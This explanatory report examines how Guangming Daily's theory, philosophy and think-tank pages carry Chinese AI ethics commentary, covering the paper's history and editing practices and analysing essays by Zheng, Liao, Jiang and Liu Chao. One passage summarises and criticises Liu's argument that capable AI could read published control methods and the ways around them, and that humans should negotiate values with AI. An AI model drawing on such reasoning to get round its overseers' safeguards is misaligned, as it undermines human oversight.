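# Guangming Daily's theory, philosophy and think-tank pages as a channel for AI ethics commentary

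## The newspaper and its pages for scholars

Guangming Daily (光明日报; *guangming* means "light") is a national newspaper that the Chinese Communist Party publishes from Beijing, mainly for educated readers. Besides news, it has specialist pages of short signed essays by academics, some of which deal with the ethics and governance of artificial intelligence. The relevant pages are the theory page (理论版), where scholars and officials explain or develop Party doctrine and policy; the philosophy page (哲学版), where academic philosophers write; and Guangming Think Tank (光明智库), a policy research page that shares its name with the newspaper unit that runs it. The weight a professor's essay on these pages deserves depends a good deal on the fact that the Party publishes the newspaper.

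### From the Democratic League to the Party

The China Democratic League, one of the small legal parties that accept Communist leadership, launched *Guangming Daily* on 16 June 1949, a few months before the People's Republic was founded. State Media Monitor's August 2026 profile *Guangming Daily* records that the Communist Party's Central Committee approved the launch and that Mao Zedong and Zhou Enlai wrote inscriptions for the first issue. In January 1953 the other minor parties joined the League as sponsors.

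Well-known intellectuals liked to publish there. Lingua Sinica's *Guangming Daily*, a short entry on a site about Chinese-language media, names the philosopher Feng Youlan and the writer Ba Jin among the contributors. Then came the Anti-Rightist Campaign of 1957, in which the Party turned on critics who had spoken up at its own invitation. It branded 18 members of the paper's staff "rightists", including the editor-in-chief, Chu Anping. From then on, according to Lingua Sinica, two Party departments supervised the paper directly: the propaganda department and the united front department, which handles relations with people outside the Party. So when the Central Committee formally became the paper's leader and sponsor in November 1982, it was taking title to something the Party had supervised for a quarter of a century. (The paper's most famous article, a 1978 essay on practice as the test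 of truth, dates from before the formal handover.)

The last step put the paper under the Central Publicity Department, the Party body that supervises the press and ideological work in China. Some accounts date this step to August 1984 and others to 1994. State Media Monitor describes an establishment plan that the Central Committee approved in August 1994. The plan made the publisher, Guangming Daily Press, a public institution directly under the Central Committee and had the Publicity Department manage it on the Committee's behalf. State Media Monitor lists the newspaper's own group profile among its sources, which is a good reason to prefer 1994. The earlier date may be a slip that later writers copied, since it has the same month.

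The state also pays for much of the operation, although the paper sells advertising and subscriptions. State Media Monitor cites a budget appropriation of 178 million yuan in 2012 and a 2026 newsprint tender, worth up to 106 million yuan, that lists fiscal funds as the source. The monitor found no independent board and no outside body that oversees the editors.

### Rank, readers and circulation

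Public institutions in China hold ranks on the same scale as officials. Guangming Daily Press has vice-ministerial rank, the same as a deputy minister.

In the summary of its social responsibility report for 2025, 光明日报 (2026) described itself as a national newspaper of thought and culture, mainly for "intellectuals". The Chinese word (知识分子) is broader than the English one and would include a schoolteacher, an engineer or a hospital doctor. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, which publishes translations of Chinese texts, describes the paper as a platform for officials, academics and analysts, distributed widely to government organisations, enterprises and state-run universities.

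Circulation fell from 1.5 million in 1987 to 800,000 by 1993, as a growing number of independent publications competed for the same readers. The editors responded by cutting political coverage and printing more about culture and science, and the paper is still known for these subjects and for education. It now reports a print circulation above one million, according to State Media Monitor. If many copies go to offices and university departments, as the CSIS description suggests, that figure is a poor guide to how many people read the essays.

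Guangming Daily is a political newspaper despite its focus on intellectual life, which State Media Monitor calls "an assigned remit, not structural autonomy". The paper's responsibility report supports this description. It counts nearly 40,000 items in 2025 on Xi Jinping's activities, instructions and speeches, which is over a hundred a day, so the total must include the paper's online outlets. The paper also published 466 issues of two special sections that explain Xi Jinping Thought, the current leader's official doctrine. The scholars' pages appear alongside this material in a print edition of sixteen pages on most weekdays.

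### What a theory article is

In Party usage, "theory" (理论) primarily means the Party's doctrine, which consists of Marxism and what successive Chinese leaders have added to it. A theory article (理论文章) is a short signed essay for a theory page. It may explain part of this doctrine or connect a question of policy or scholarship to it.

Offices of the Publicity Department and the broadcasting regulator included six articles from Guangming Daily's theory department in their list of the fifty best theory articles of 2025. Two of the six were, in translation, "A Philosophical Account of the Essential Content of Humanistic Economics" and "The Threefold Meaning of 'Maintaining Historical Patience'", which takes the quoted phrase from the Party's 2022 congress report. Both titles appear in 光明日报's *孙明泉同志事迹材料* (2026), a file the newspaper compiled to praise Sun Mingquan, the head of its theory department.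 Its favourable descriptions of him are therefore weak evidence, but it is quite specific about who edits what.

*人工智能重塑智库研究模式的四个维度* (宋 and 卢, 2026), which discusses how AI is changing the work of think tanks, is an example of how such an essay is organised. 宋 and 卢, both at Renmin University's school of smart governance, open with a line from the State Council, China's cabinet, calling for new ways of doing research with AI. They then divide the subject into four "dimensions" (data, method, staff, and the safety of results) and go through them in order, pairing each weakness with a remedy. On data, for instance, they say that interview notes sit in unstructured files and that different projects define the same indicator differently. They propose using AI to collect, clean and label the material, and building shared databases.

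Their handling of evidence is typical of newspaper writing. They report that a Tsinghua University "silicon-based experiment" used language models in place of human subjects in classic psychology and management studies, and that the models reproduced the results at a fairly high rate. They don't name the researchers or give the rate, and a journal's referees would ask for both. They do add that simulated values still differ from real ones and that people must check them.

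A journal paper has references, a review of earlier work and usually peer review, while a theory article has to fit on part of a newspaper page and persuade readers who may never open a journal. Its author is a scholar or official making a general argument, not a reporter describing an event. An editorial gives the newspaper's own view, but a theory article carries the author's name and post and formally expresses the author's views, even though a Party newspaper has chosen to print them.

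Academics have reasons to write in this form besides wanting to be useful to the Party. Digest journals reprint articles they rate highly, and 光明日报's merit file lists these reprints among the department's successes. According to the responsibility report, one of these journals, *Xinhua Digest* (新华文摘), reprinted 26 of the nearly 500 articles in the paper's theory weeklies in 2025.

An essay's appearance on Guangming Daily's online theory channel does not prove that it ever ran on the printed theory page, because the channel mixes reprints with other material. 宋 and 卢, for example, wrote their article for *Chinese Social Sciences Today*, the newspaper of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), the state research academy for the humanities and social sciences. The channel reprinted it on 21 July 2026. Readers can check an essay's source in the line under its headline.

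### The theory page and the philosophy page

The paper's theory department edits all three pages. According to the merit file, it works under the editorial board and produces a special section on Xi Jinping Thought and eight academic weeklies: political theory, economics, philosophy, history, Party history, world history, the National Social Science Fund (the state's main grant programme for these subjects) and think tanks. Sun has run the department since November 2023. An essay on AI and employment could as easily appear on the economics page as on the theory page, so a count limited to the three pages could miss it.

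The special section comes first in the file's account of the department's work and is probably the department's top priority. It has carried more than 1,200 articles since the Party congress of October 2022, over thirty of them by the study groups of provincial Party leaderships.

Guangming Daily has long published weekly pages for scholars. Beijing Language and Culture University's *The Guangming Institute of Literary Heritage* (2025) dates one of them, *Literary Heritage*, to 1 March 1954, and notes that the newspaper entrusted the editing to outside academics. Today the theory department's own staff select and edit the articles for its pages.

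The merit file does not include founding dates for the theory and philosophy pages. According to his career record, Sun joined the theory department as an editor in July 1990, so the department existed by then.

The file is slightly inconsistent about how often the theory page appears. It lists political theory as a weekly, but it also describes an interview column, begun in March 2026, that appeared on the theory page twice a week, so the page must have come out at least that often during the column's run. The interviews were with more than twenty prominent scholars, including the economist Justin Yifu Lin and the historian Ge Jianxiong. The basic format is the single signed essay, but the department has added round-table dialogues and a "youth forum". It also runs themed series, such as more than twenty articles on humanistic economics, a school that studies how culture and economic growth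 support each other.

The philosophy page is less well documented. The file lists it as an academic weekly but gives no details specific to it, and describes the round tables and the youth forum as innovations of the department as a whole. The figure of nearly 500 articles a year cannot be used to estimate the page's output either. Eight pages a week would make over 400 pages a year, so 500 articles would be barely more than one per page, which is too few for a broadsheet. Either the weeklies skip many weeks or the paper counted only some of its articles.

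Many readers will see these essays on a phone. The department's WeChat account, Guangming Theory (光明理论), sends more than 600 items a year to over 200,000 followers. The department also turns articles into short videos and illustrated summaries.

### Guangming Think Tank and the drive to build think tanks

The third page grew out of a government campaign, or at least alongside one. Chinese ministries and academies had long had research institutes that advised them. After the Party congress of 2012, the leadership decided it wanted more and better ones, and on 20 January 2015 the general offices of the Central Committee and the State Council issued guidelines on "new types of think tanks with Chinese characteristics" (*关于加强中国特色新型智库建设的意见*). The guidelines present think tanks as a support for Party and government decisions, a part of modern governance, and a carrier of "soft power" that can spread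 Chinese values abroad. They do not list independence from the state, which many Western think tanks advertise, as a purpose.

A few selected think tanks then gained money and status. In November 2015 a leading group of the Central Committee approved a pilot scheme for "national high-end think tanks", and 中国社会科学网's *国家高端智库建设试点工作启动* (2015) reports the launch meeting in Beijing on 1 December. It also quotes Li Wei, then head of the State Council's research centre, as saying that the building of Chinese think tanks had "entered a new era".

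Guangming Daily had a think-tank page by 13 January 2016 at the latest. *新亮点 新态势 新思考* (王, 曲 and colleagues, 2016), a review of the think-tank year 2015, appeared that day on page 14 under the heading "Theory Weekly · Think Tank". Its seven writers signed on behalf of the newspaper's Think Tank Research and Release Center (光明日报智库研究与发布中心). Unlike a theory article, it was a research report by the newspaper's own centre about the institutions the centre covers. 王 and colleagues identified the growing closeness of think tanks and the media as one trend, and their centre was a fair example of it.

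Ten years later the merit file lists the think-tank page among the theory department's eight weeklies and does not mention the centre. The centre may belong to the department, or the department may have taken over the page. The first explanation is a little more likely, because the 2016 heading already placed the page inside *Theory Weekly*.

The centre's best-known project is the Chinese Think Tank Index (CTTI), a searchable database of institutions rather than a ranking. Nanjing University and Guangming Daily released it in December 2016 at a forum with almost 700 participants. *2016中国智库治理论坛在南京大学举行* (2016), a newsletter notice about the forum, calls it the country's first specialised search engine and data platform for think tanks and credits the think-tank research centres of the university and the newspaper with developing it. Lanzhou University's *LZU’s 3 research institutes selected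 into first patch of CTTI* gives the same joint credit and puts the first batch at 489 institutes. Shanghai Academy (2017), which joined when the index added more institutions in December 2017, also credits both centres.

By contrast, Nanjing University's *Center of Chinese Think Tank Studies and Evaluation* states that "the center developed" the index, meaning the university's own centre. Three outside accounts say it was developed jointly, but two of them come from institutions that had just been admitted and were probably repeating what the organisers told them. Most likely, Nanjing built the database, since the dean of its School of Information Management directed the centre, while the newspaper contributed its name, contacts and publicity. The merit file fits this reading, since it describes the theory department's more recent support for the Nanjing centre's forum on think-tank governance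 as exclusive "academic communication", meaning press coverage.

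## How an article is commissioned, edited and signed

Guangming Daily publishes little about how its theory department handles a manuscript. The best evidence is the printed articles and calls for submissions, though most of the calls are for neighbouring pages and some are more than ten years old. These sources give useful information about length, outside review and bylines. Evidence about rewriting is limited to a famous case from 1978 and a remark that one author posted with his 2023 draft.

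### Invitations and submissions

Guangming Daily's merit file on Sun Mingquan describes the theory department's work as 策选编发, roughly "plan, select, edit and issue". The file's examples show that planning comes first. The department organised series on the 80th anniversary of victory in the war against Japan, the leadership's annual conference on economic policy, and the annual sessions of the national legislature. In October 2025 it also held a seminar on the latest full meeting of the Central Committee with the research office of the Central Party School, which trains senior officials.

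Editors know most of these dates well in advance, so they can line up authors early, and a seminar is a convenient place to find them. It is fairly safe to infer that editors invite authors directly, because a newspaper that wants a series in time for an anniversary can hardly rely on unsolicited submissions.

Three AI essays from 2026 may have come about in this way. Xi Jinping opened that year's World AI Conference with a speech urging countries to put people first and direct AI to good ends. *贯通创新、治理和共享 护航人工智能行稳致远* (Zheng Qinghua, 2026), *向上向善，携手推进全球人工智能治理* (Liao Fan, 2026) and *人工智能治理的伦理意蕴* (Jiang Yong, 2026) all quote the same sentence from the speech in their first two paragraphs. Liao's essay appeared on 9 September and Jiang's two days later, and both begin with the same 24 characters, about world changes unseen in a century and a new technological revolution.

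An editor may have asked each of the three to write about the speech, but they could also have written unprompted. Their shared opening is a stock formula from official documents, and any academic who follows politics knows that a new speech by Xi makes an article timely.

Scholars can submit unsolicited work to at least one of the department's pages. In *“国家社科基金”专刊、专栏征稿启事* (2012), the office that runs the National Social Science Fund invited grant holders and other social scientists to write for the fund's page in Guangming Daily. It wanted 2,000 to 3,000 characters (very roughly 1,300 to 2,000 English words), with a clear point of view and a plain style. Authors had to give their post and institution and state whether the article came out of a fund project. They sent their articles to the fund's office, not to the newspaper, so the funder made the first selection. Authors who heard nothing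 for three months were free to use the piece elsewhere.

Guangming Daily also gets material from conferences. In 2019 it organised a seminar on the spirit of "patriotic striving" with the Publicity Department of Shaanxi province and Xi'an Jiaotong University. In their call for papers, *第二届“爱国奋斗”精神研讨会征文启事* (2019), the organisers asked for unpublished research of about 8,000 characters, guided by Xi Jinping Thought and holding "correct" views. Experts would judge the entries, the organisers would collect the successful ones in a book, and Guangming Daily would print the best. A paper of that length would need heavy cutting to fit on a newspaper page.

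### Cutting and review

The editors of Guangming Daily's page on the Chinese classics (国学版) accepted essays of up to 10,000 characters for a 2013 column by doctoral students and recent PhDs. They announced that they would cut each one to under 3,000 for lack of space.

The column's review process was also stricter than that of many journals. After the editors made a first selection, the author's doctoral supervisor had to recommend the essay in writing. Two or three academics then refereed it, and any one of them could veto it. The newspaper promised to print the names of the supervisor and the referees with the article, whereas journals normally keep referees anonymous.

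The theory and philosophy pages do not necessarily work like this. The column was a competition for beginners, co-sponsored by a charitable fund, and the classics page is not among the eight weeklies that the theory department now edits. The merit file mentions no outside referees for those eight. For an ordinary essay on AI ethics, an editor most likely decides and a superior approves, with any political check made along the same chain of command. This is a guess based on how the paper is organised, and no published procedure confirms it.

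### Column title, headline and byline

The printed articles are better evidence for the last steps. Each of the three AI essays has a column title. Zheng's is "Guangming Forum" (光明论坛), Liao's is "Special Focus" (特别关注), and Jiang's is "Study, Reflect, Practise, Understand" (学思践悟), which suits an essay that draws lessons from a leader's speech. The titles are the newspaper's own labels, so they are a clue to what the editors wanted each article for.

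Next comes the byline, with the author's post in brackets. Zheng is the Party secretary of Tongji University and a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, while Jiang is a lecturer in the school of Marxism at Nanjing Normal University. Liao signs with two posts, one of them at a centre for research on Xi Jinping Thought. A reader learns from these lines how senior an author is, but not whether the paper commissioned the essay or who edited it. (The code of the web versions has an "author" field with a different name in it, presumably that of a web editor. Citation software that relies on this field will credit the essays to the wrong people.)

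It is harder to know who wrote the headlines. Liao's headline, roughly "Upward and Toward the Good: Advancing Global AI Governance Hand in Hand", borrows two expressions from a sentence by Xi that the essay quotes. Either Liao or an editor could have written it.

None of the three essays has an editor's note (编者按), an unsigned paragraph explaining why a publication is printing something. *Red Flag Manuscripts* (红旗文稿), a sister journal of the Party's theoretical journal *Qiushi*, printed such a note, for example, above *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026), a group of essays. The editors wrote that AI brings large benefits along with risks to values and ethics, and that people must therefore keep their position as the "subject" that directs the technology. For this reason they had invited three scholars to discuss the matter from different angles, "for readers' reference". The note makes clear that the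 journal asked for the essays, which a byline alone would not show, and it gives the conclusion before the essays begin.

### The 1978 essay

Guangming Daily printed its most famous article, "Practice is the Sole Criterion for Testing Truth" (实践是检验真理的唯一标准), on 11 May 1978 under the signature "special commentator" (特约评论员), which hid the author's name. The date and signature appear in the online dictionary zdic.net's entry on the newspaper, which is copied from the encyclopedia Baidu Baike. The article argued that results in practice decide whether a theory is true. Published less than two years after Mao's death, it attacked the leaders who proposed to uphold whatever Mao had decided, and it helped prepare for the reforms that Deng Xiaoping began at the end of that year.

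The usual account of the essay's origin rests largely on the participants' later recollections. An editor at the paper asked Hu Fuming, who taught philosophy at Nanjing University, for an article, and Hu wrote the first draft. The editors meant it for the philosophy page but then decided that the argument deserved more than a specialist page. The essay went through several rounds of rewriting, in which staff of the Central Party School took a large part, and ran on the front page without Hu's name. The participants have disagreed about how much of the final text each of them wrote.

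So the paper's editors could take an academic's draft and, with outside help, turn it into a political document. The change of signature mattered as much as the rewriting. Readers could have taken an essay signed by a university teacher as one man's opinion, but "special commentator" suggested that somebody important stood behind it. This was an extraordinary case, at a moment when the leadership was divided, and it doesn't show how much an editor changes in an ordinary week.

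### Liu Chao's manuscript

A recent example is Liu Chao, a professor at Beijing Normal University who studies the psychology and neuroscience of moral behaviour. He wrote for Guangming Daily about value alignment (价值对齐), the effort to make an AI system's goals and behaviour agree with human values. His laboratory's website carries an English version of his manuscript, *From “Values Calibration” to “Shared Values Calibration”* (Liu, 2023), dated 8 June 2023. "Calibration" here is another translation of "alignment".

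In the remark about editing, which appears in a note above the text, Liu almost certainly means that the version in Guangming Daily was "significantly modified", since he calls the manuscript "the original text". Read literally, the note's clumsy English would mean the reverse, that the manuscript is a modified form of the printed article. Liu does not name the person who made the changes. The rest of the translation is also rough (John Rawls's veil of ignorance has become a "curtain"), so its exact wording deserves little weight.

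Liu begins by dividing other researchers into two camps. Some treat AI as a tool and want to align it with human preferences, human rights or the outcome of a democratic vote. Liu objects that they assume people are rational, when research in economics and psychology has found that emotion and intuition drive most human behavior. Others, including Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences (CAS), the state research academy for the natural sciences, treat AI as a partner and want to give it empathy and altruism. Liu thinks they consider only the pleasant emotions and overlook hatred, fear and prejudice.

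Developers try to train unpleasant behaviour out of their models by having people rate the answers. Liu thinks this cannot work completely, because a system has to understand bad intentions to refuse them. His example is a request to fill a sugar bottle with arsenic and put it in the cupboard. An AI that has not learned about malice would comply, but one that has might learn to practise it.

A more practical difficulty, Liu writes, is that researchers discuss their methods of controlling AI on the internet, often along with ways around them, and a capable system will be able to read all of it. He contrasts this openness with creation myths, in which the gods keep control partly because human beings do not know how they were made.

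From this he concludes that people should give up human-centred thinking and negotiate openly with future AI about values that both sides can accept. He rejects survival as the common goal because he believes that curiosity overtakes it in a sufficiently intelligent species. Instead he proposes exploring, changing and creating, which he abbreviates to EC2. These activities have no end point, and he thinks that people and AI could measure them. He even suggests scoring people on them to measure how much value each person has, and he admits that the changes his plan requires may not always be pleasant. He hopes that consciousness, emotion or creativity will give people an irreplaceable part in the project, but he is not sure that any of them will.

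This argument has a gap, because reading about a safeguard does not by itself enable an AI to defeat it. If an AI could defeat every safeguard, it is not obvious why it would keep an agreement with the people who built them. Liu seems to answer that a goal the AI really shares needs no enforcement, but this leaves the original problem of making sure the AI shares it.

The manuscript cannot be compared with what Guangming Daily printed, because the laboratory's site gives neither the title nor the date of the printed article, and it does not appear in searches. It is therefore unknown which of these ideas reached the paper's readers, whether the tone changed, how much of the manuscript's length (about 3,000 words in English) survived, or why the changes were made. The case is good evidence only that a contributor in 2023 regarded the editing as substantial.

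The manuscript may not be Liu's settled view either. In the abstract of their 2025 paper *由“心”及“智”*, published in *Psychological Science* (心理科学), Jin Shaoxiong and Liu propose building psychological mechanisms into AI systems to make them more trustworthy and a better fit for human values. This is much closer to the alignment research that Liu criticised in 2023. Beijing Normal University's page for his laboratory still lists the earlier essay beside news of his later appointments, which include the deputy directorship of a Beijing key laboratory for AI safety and "superalignment", the alignment of systems more capable than people. Posting the original manuscript does not seem to have harmed his career.

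### Why scholars write for the paper

A scholar who agrees to heavy cutting, and perhaps rewriting, presumably expects something in return. The clearest record of what that might be is the 2012 call from the fund's office, which offered only a modest incentive. A good, well-received article could be a factor when its author applied for a new grant or asked the fund to sign off a finished project.

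Seven months later the office improved the terms. From 1 July 2013 it would pay generously for any article of more than 1,500 characters on the fund's pages in Guangming Daily or *Chinese Social Sciences Today*. The fee would depend on the article's length and the response to it. The office would also count each such article as an "important result" and an important factor in decisions on grants. It said the aim was to encourage scholars to contribute, which suggests that it had been receiving fewer good articles than it wanted.

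This is a considerable reward for a social scientist who writes a few pages. Liu is the kind of author the office had in mind, since Beijing Normal University's page lists two major grants to him from the fund, in 2012 and 2019. But nothing connects his AI essay with either grant or shows that it ran on the fund's page.

The terms applied only to the fund's pages, so an essay on the theory or philosophy page may not have earned the same credit. The office may also have changed them since. Each university decides for itself how much a newspaper article counts towards promotion, and the fund's figure of 1,500 characters does not indicate any university's threshold or the grade of journal it treats as equivalent.

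A lecturer like Jiang may well want the credit for a promotion, but Zheng already runs the Party organisation of a major university and is more likely to be attracted by the readership. According to the merit file, university schools of Marxism use many of the department's articles as study material, and officials consult them to learn the Party's latest doctrine. Ambitious politicians have used the paper too. According to the zdic.net entry, Xi Jinping, then Party secretary of Zhejiang province, published an article there on 21 June 2005 about the "Red Boat spirit", named after the boat on which the Party's founding congress ended.

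## Who writes about AI and how they frame it

In August and September 2026 Guangming Daily printed three signed essays on AI governance, by Zheng (7 August), Liao (9 September) and Jiang (11 September). Liu Chao's 2023 article, known only from his manuscript, brings the sample to four, which is too few for statistics. The three recent essays also appeared within five weeks of one another and all respond to the same speech by Xi, so they are decent evidence of how the paper treats a speech on AI by the leader but weak evidence of what it prints at other times.

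No firm evidence links the three pieces to the theory, philosophy or think-tank page either. The web versions place Liao's piece on page 12 and Jiang's on page 6 without naming those pages, and Zheng's essay ran in a comment column. Several items on the paper's website and video channel add context, but they may not have passed through the same editors.

### The authors

Of the four printed pieces, only Liao's comes from CASS, CAS, Tsinghua University or Peking University, the institutions a reader might expect to supply most authors. Liao directs the CASS Institute of World Economics and Politics. The other writers work at Tongji, Nanjing Normal and Beijing Normal universities.

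The online items come from equally scattered institutions. *智能机器人如何从工具迈向操作性主体* (2026) ("How Intelligent Robots Move from Tools to Operative Subjects") is by Cai Hengjin, a professor of computing at Wuhan University. Lu Di's *向善而行* (2026) is the transcript of a video talk by a media researcher at the Communication University of China. Song Yajuan's *如何给智能体划边界？* (2026) ("How to Draw Boundaries for Agents?") reports a lecture by Fang Binxing of Guangzhou University, an engineer best known for his part in building China's internet censorship system. The Tsinghua philosopher Xia Ying is the guest in Guangming Daily's video podcast *AI时代人要学点哲学* (2026) ("In the Age of AI People Should Learn Some Philosophy"). Adding 宋 and 卢 of Renmin University brings the total to nine items. Two come from the expected four institutions, and none come from Peking University or CAS. A sample of nine could easily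 miss a pattern, but it gives no support to the idea that a few elite institutions dominate the subject.

Only one of the nine authors is a philosopher, which is surprising for commentary on ethics. That philosopher appears in a podcast, and none of the four authors in print works in a philosophy department.

Chinese philosophers do study the subject. On 1 November 2026 more than thirty scholars met at Beijing Normal University to launch a project, led by the philosopher Dong Chunyu, on aligning generative AI with human values. The website's report, *“生成式人工智能的价值观对齐研究”暨国家社科基金重大项目开题论证会召开* (2026), lists participants from CASS, Peking University, Fudan and a dozen other institutions. The National Social Science Fund is paying for the project and has its own page in Guangming Daily, so the project's members have an obvious route into the paper.

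### What the printed essays argue

Zheng, Liao and Jiang start from the same sentence by Xi but go on to write about rather different things.

| | Zheng | Liao | Jiang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main concern | Making AI reliable enough for real use | Obstacles to global governance | The place of human beings |
| Risks | Unreliable results in medicine, transport and engineering; a lasting gap between countries | Monopoly and rivalry among states; faulty models; misuse by terrorists and criminals | Loss of human judgement; opaque and biased algorithms |
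| Support for the argument | Engineering practice | Chinese diplomacy and a UN envoy | Marx |
| Remedies | Safety built in from the design stage; stricter rules for riskier uses | Training for poorer countries; China–US dialogue; ethics review | Human final decisions; ethics review; clear legal duties |

Zheng makes the best technical point of the three. He argues that a model's best result in the laboratory shows that a technology is possible, but society will adopt it only if its worst results in ordinary use are good enough. He calls these the ceiling and the floor, and thinks the next stage of competition will be largely about the floor. This leads him to conclude that regulators who inspect the finished product act too late, because risk can enter when developers choose the data, set the objective, train the model or deploy it, and copying the model then spreads the fault.

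Liao divides safety risks by where they come from. Some arise inside the system, such as invented facts, bias and software flaws. Others "spill over" because terrorists and criminal groups can get capable models cheaply, through open-source releases or commercial access, and use them for deepfakes, cyberattacks or making dangerous materials. He thinks better technology and industry regulation should deal with the first group. For the second, he wants governments to share information and regulate across borders, and suggests they borrow from the nuclear non-proliferation system.

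Liao's comparison with nuclear non-proliferation is the closest the printed essays come to discussing catastrophe, and it deserves more space than he gives it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty accepts five nuclear-weapon states and forbids all others to join them. Liao objects to this kind of inequality in AI, accusing "individual countries" of using security as a pretext to hold others back. He presumably means the narrower part of the system that keeps weapons materials away from non-state groups. But controls strict enough to keep a model from terrorists would probably also restrict some legitimate users in poor countries, and he does not discuss this trade-off.

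He also asks governments to judge the risks of different kinds of model objectively and avoid "one-sided" blame. He may be defending open-source models, which he has just listed as a channel for misuse.

Liao mentions unemployment only when paraphrasing the UN envoy Amandeep Gill, who warned that AI may put people out of work in places without the right institutions, skills and data. Jiang does not mention it. Both refer to loss of control, Jiang in a single phrase and Liao in a sentence or two about keeping AI from becoming a power above humanity, but neither describes how this could happen.

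### Values without "value alignment"

Liao and Jiang both call for the "common values of all humanity" (全人类共同价值) to shape the values of AI. The phrase is an established diplomatic formula of Xi's, and he lists these values as peace, development, fairness, justice, democracy and freedom. Its meaning here partly overlaps with that of value alignment (价值对齐), a term neither writer uses.

The wording almost certainly comes from his conference speech. It reappears in *人工智能当有四重“文心”* (2026), a short essay that the paper's website posted on 24 July, as part of China's four proposals on AI governance. So even in the sentence that comes closest to the alignment problem, the two authors are using official language.

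It does little to solve that problem. A developer still has to decide what "fairness" requires of a model that ranks job applicants, and people who all endorse the word will disagree about the ranking. Liao and Jiang also want AI to respect the ethical traditions of different civilisations, but do not say which should prevail when a tradition conflicts with a common value. They clearly oppose one country's values spreading through its technical standards or exported models. That concern is reasonable, though in principle it applies to Chinese exports too.

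The online items use the technical term "value alignment" more freely. Lu calls it an important precondition of "AI for good" (智能向善), the official phrase for AI development directed to human benefit, and considers it even more a problem of global governance than of engineering. The July essay compares training a model to a traditional education. The model first processes enormous amounts of text, like a child reciting the classics. Developers then train it on examples of good answers, as a teacher would, and finally people rate its answers, like elders correcting the young. The comparison gets the order of the stages roughly right, though neither education nor training guarantees good behavior.

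Speakers at the project launch in Beijing were more careful. The philosopher Tian Haiping distinguished 价值对齐 from 价值观对齐, both of which would be "value alignment" in English. Tian uses the first in its ordinary, mainly technical sense. The second concerns the whole outlook on values of particular people in a particular culture. Bie Rongfang, who works on AI at the same university, said that developers train a model on a substitute for what they really want, and that nobody can be sure the two match. Ren Xiaoming of Sichuan University asked whose values would serve as the standard.

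### Marx and Confucius

Jiang quotes Marx in every section of the essay. One passage, on machines as "organs of the human brain" made by human hands, comes from the *Grundrisse*, Marx's notebooks of 1857–58. Marxist writers on AI seem to favour it. Lan also uses it in *Historical Materialist Reflections on the Development of Artificial Intelligence*, an article on a Marxist research site, and like Jiang treats the free and full development of human beings as the final test of technology.

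But on Lan's reading, technology harms workers under capitalism because private owners use it for profit, and the remedy is to change the relations of production. Jiang's newspaper essay omits this argument entirely and presents Marx as a humanist who thinks people matter more than machines, a view hardly any Western ethicist would dispute. Liao does blame the "logic of capital", but only when writing about "some developed countries", and without citing Marx.

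The July essay on the website draws heavily on Confucian thought, which plays no real part in the printed essays. The author matches each of the four Chinese proposals with classical quotations, pairing a call for safety with the old advice to remember danger in times of peace, and opposition to broad national-security restrictions with "do not do to others what you would not want yourself". The author starts with the policy and then finds a classical text to suit it. The essay does not offer a distinctively Confucian theory of AI ethics, because the same quotations could support quite different policies.

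The writers share a vocabulary but disagree slightly about whether technology is neutral. Liao writes that AI technology is neutral in itself and that everything depends on its use. The July essay concludes that technology is never wholly neutral, while Jiang thinks people's values enter into a tool's design as well as its use. If Liao is right, regulators could concentrate on users. The other view makes developers responsible as well. It fits the evidence on biased training data much better, and Liao seems to assume it when calling for ethics review during research.

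### Jiang's essay, paragraph by paragraph

Jiang's essay, "The Ethical Meaning of AI Governance", is a good example of the form. Its nine paragraphs are divided into an opening and three titled sections.

The opening goes from the state of the world to the promise and problems of AI, then to Xi's sentence. Jiang describes the sentence as fixing the direction for ethical governance and presents the essay as a way to understand it better. The essay therefore takes its conclusion as given, then explains and supports it.

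In the second paragraph, which begins the section on putting people first, Jiang quotes Marx's early remark that human beings can apply an "inherent standard" to the things they make, and interprets the standard as moral judgement, which AI lacks. This goes beyond what Marx wrote, since he was contrasting people with animals and went on to speak of making things according to the laws of beauty. Jiang then argues that education should strengthen critical thinking so that people do not lose their own intelligence as machines gain more.

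In the third paragraph, Jiang makes the essay's most definite proposal, that algorithms may advise on court judgments, medical diagnosis and the allocation of resources, but a human must make the final decision. Jiang also asks for strict ethics review of algorithms in tutoring and public services. The fourth paragraph turns to the world as a whole, with the common values of humanity and the warning about hegemony.

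In the shorter second section, Jiang first uses the machine passage from Marx to argue that AI, however human it seems, is a tool without self-awareness or purposes of its own. The next paragraph begins with another quotation from Xi, who compared AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily. Jiang then names opaque algorithms, biased data and decisions that nobody can explain as faults, and connects them with people's rights to information, fair treatment and redress.

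In the seventh paragraph, which opens the last section, Jiang cites Marx's idea that everything in the modern age contains its opposite. Jiang concludes that AI can improve welfare or worsen injustice and loss of control, and that development and governance must go together. In the eighth paragraph, the most sensible in the essay, Jiang argues that ethical principles have little effect until someone turns them into rules that people can apply and check, with duties for developers, deployers and users and penalties for violations. In the ninth, Jiang calls for flexible enforcement and international cooperation, and ends by repeating most of the sentence from Xi that opened the essay.

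Jiang's essay discusses no cases. It names no court that has used an algorithm, no patient harmed by one and no company. At least one case would have strengthened the demand that a human make the final decision, because people who work with a usually reliable system tend to approve its advice without much thought, and a judge who signs whatever the software recommends still satisfies Jiang's rule.

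### Official documents behind the essays

The timing of Jiang's eighth paragraph is a little odd, because by September 2026 China already had the kind of rules Jiang calls for there. *Ethical oversight aims at AI for common good* (2026), a China Daily comment article from April, describes new trial rules on the ethics review of AI. The rules cover procedures from application to emergency review, with particular attention to three kinds of system: human-machine combinations that affect behaviour, emotions or health; models that can shape public opinion; and highly autonomous decision systems where safety is at stake.

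A national standards committee for cybersecurity released the "Ethics-Safety Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Applications 1.0" on 19 May. Jiang Chenglong and Shi Ruipeng's *Guideline calls for human-centric AI* (2026) names Tsinghua University, Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek among the drafters. The guidelines require means of human control and emergency intervention at key stages. They also advise users to treat AI as an aid to real life and avoid becoming emotionally dependent on it.

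Neither Liao nor Jiang mentions either document, though both recommend ethics review and human control. They also omit some of the documents' more concrete concerns, such as models that shape public opinion and users who grow attached to a chatbot. Zheng's proposal for stricter treatment of medical diagnosis, self-driving cars and public decisions is closer to the April rules, but regulators everywhere commonly sort uses by risk.

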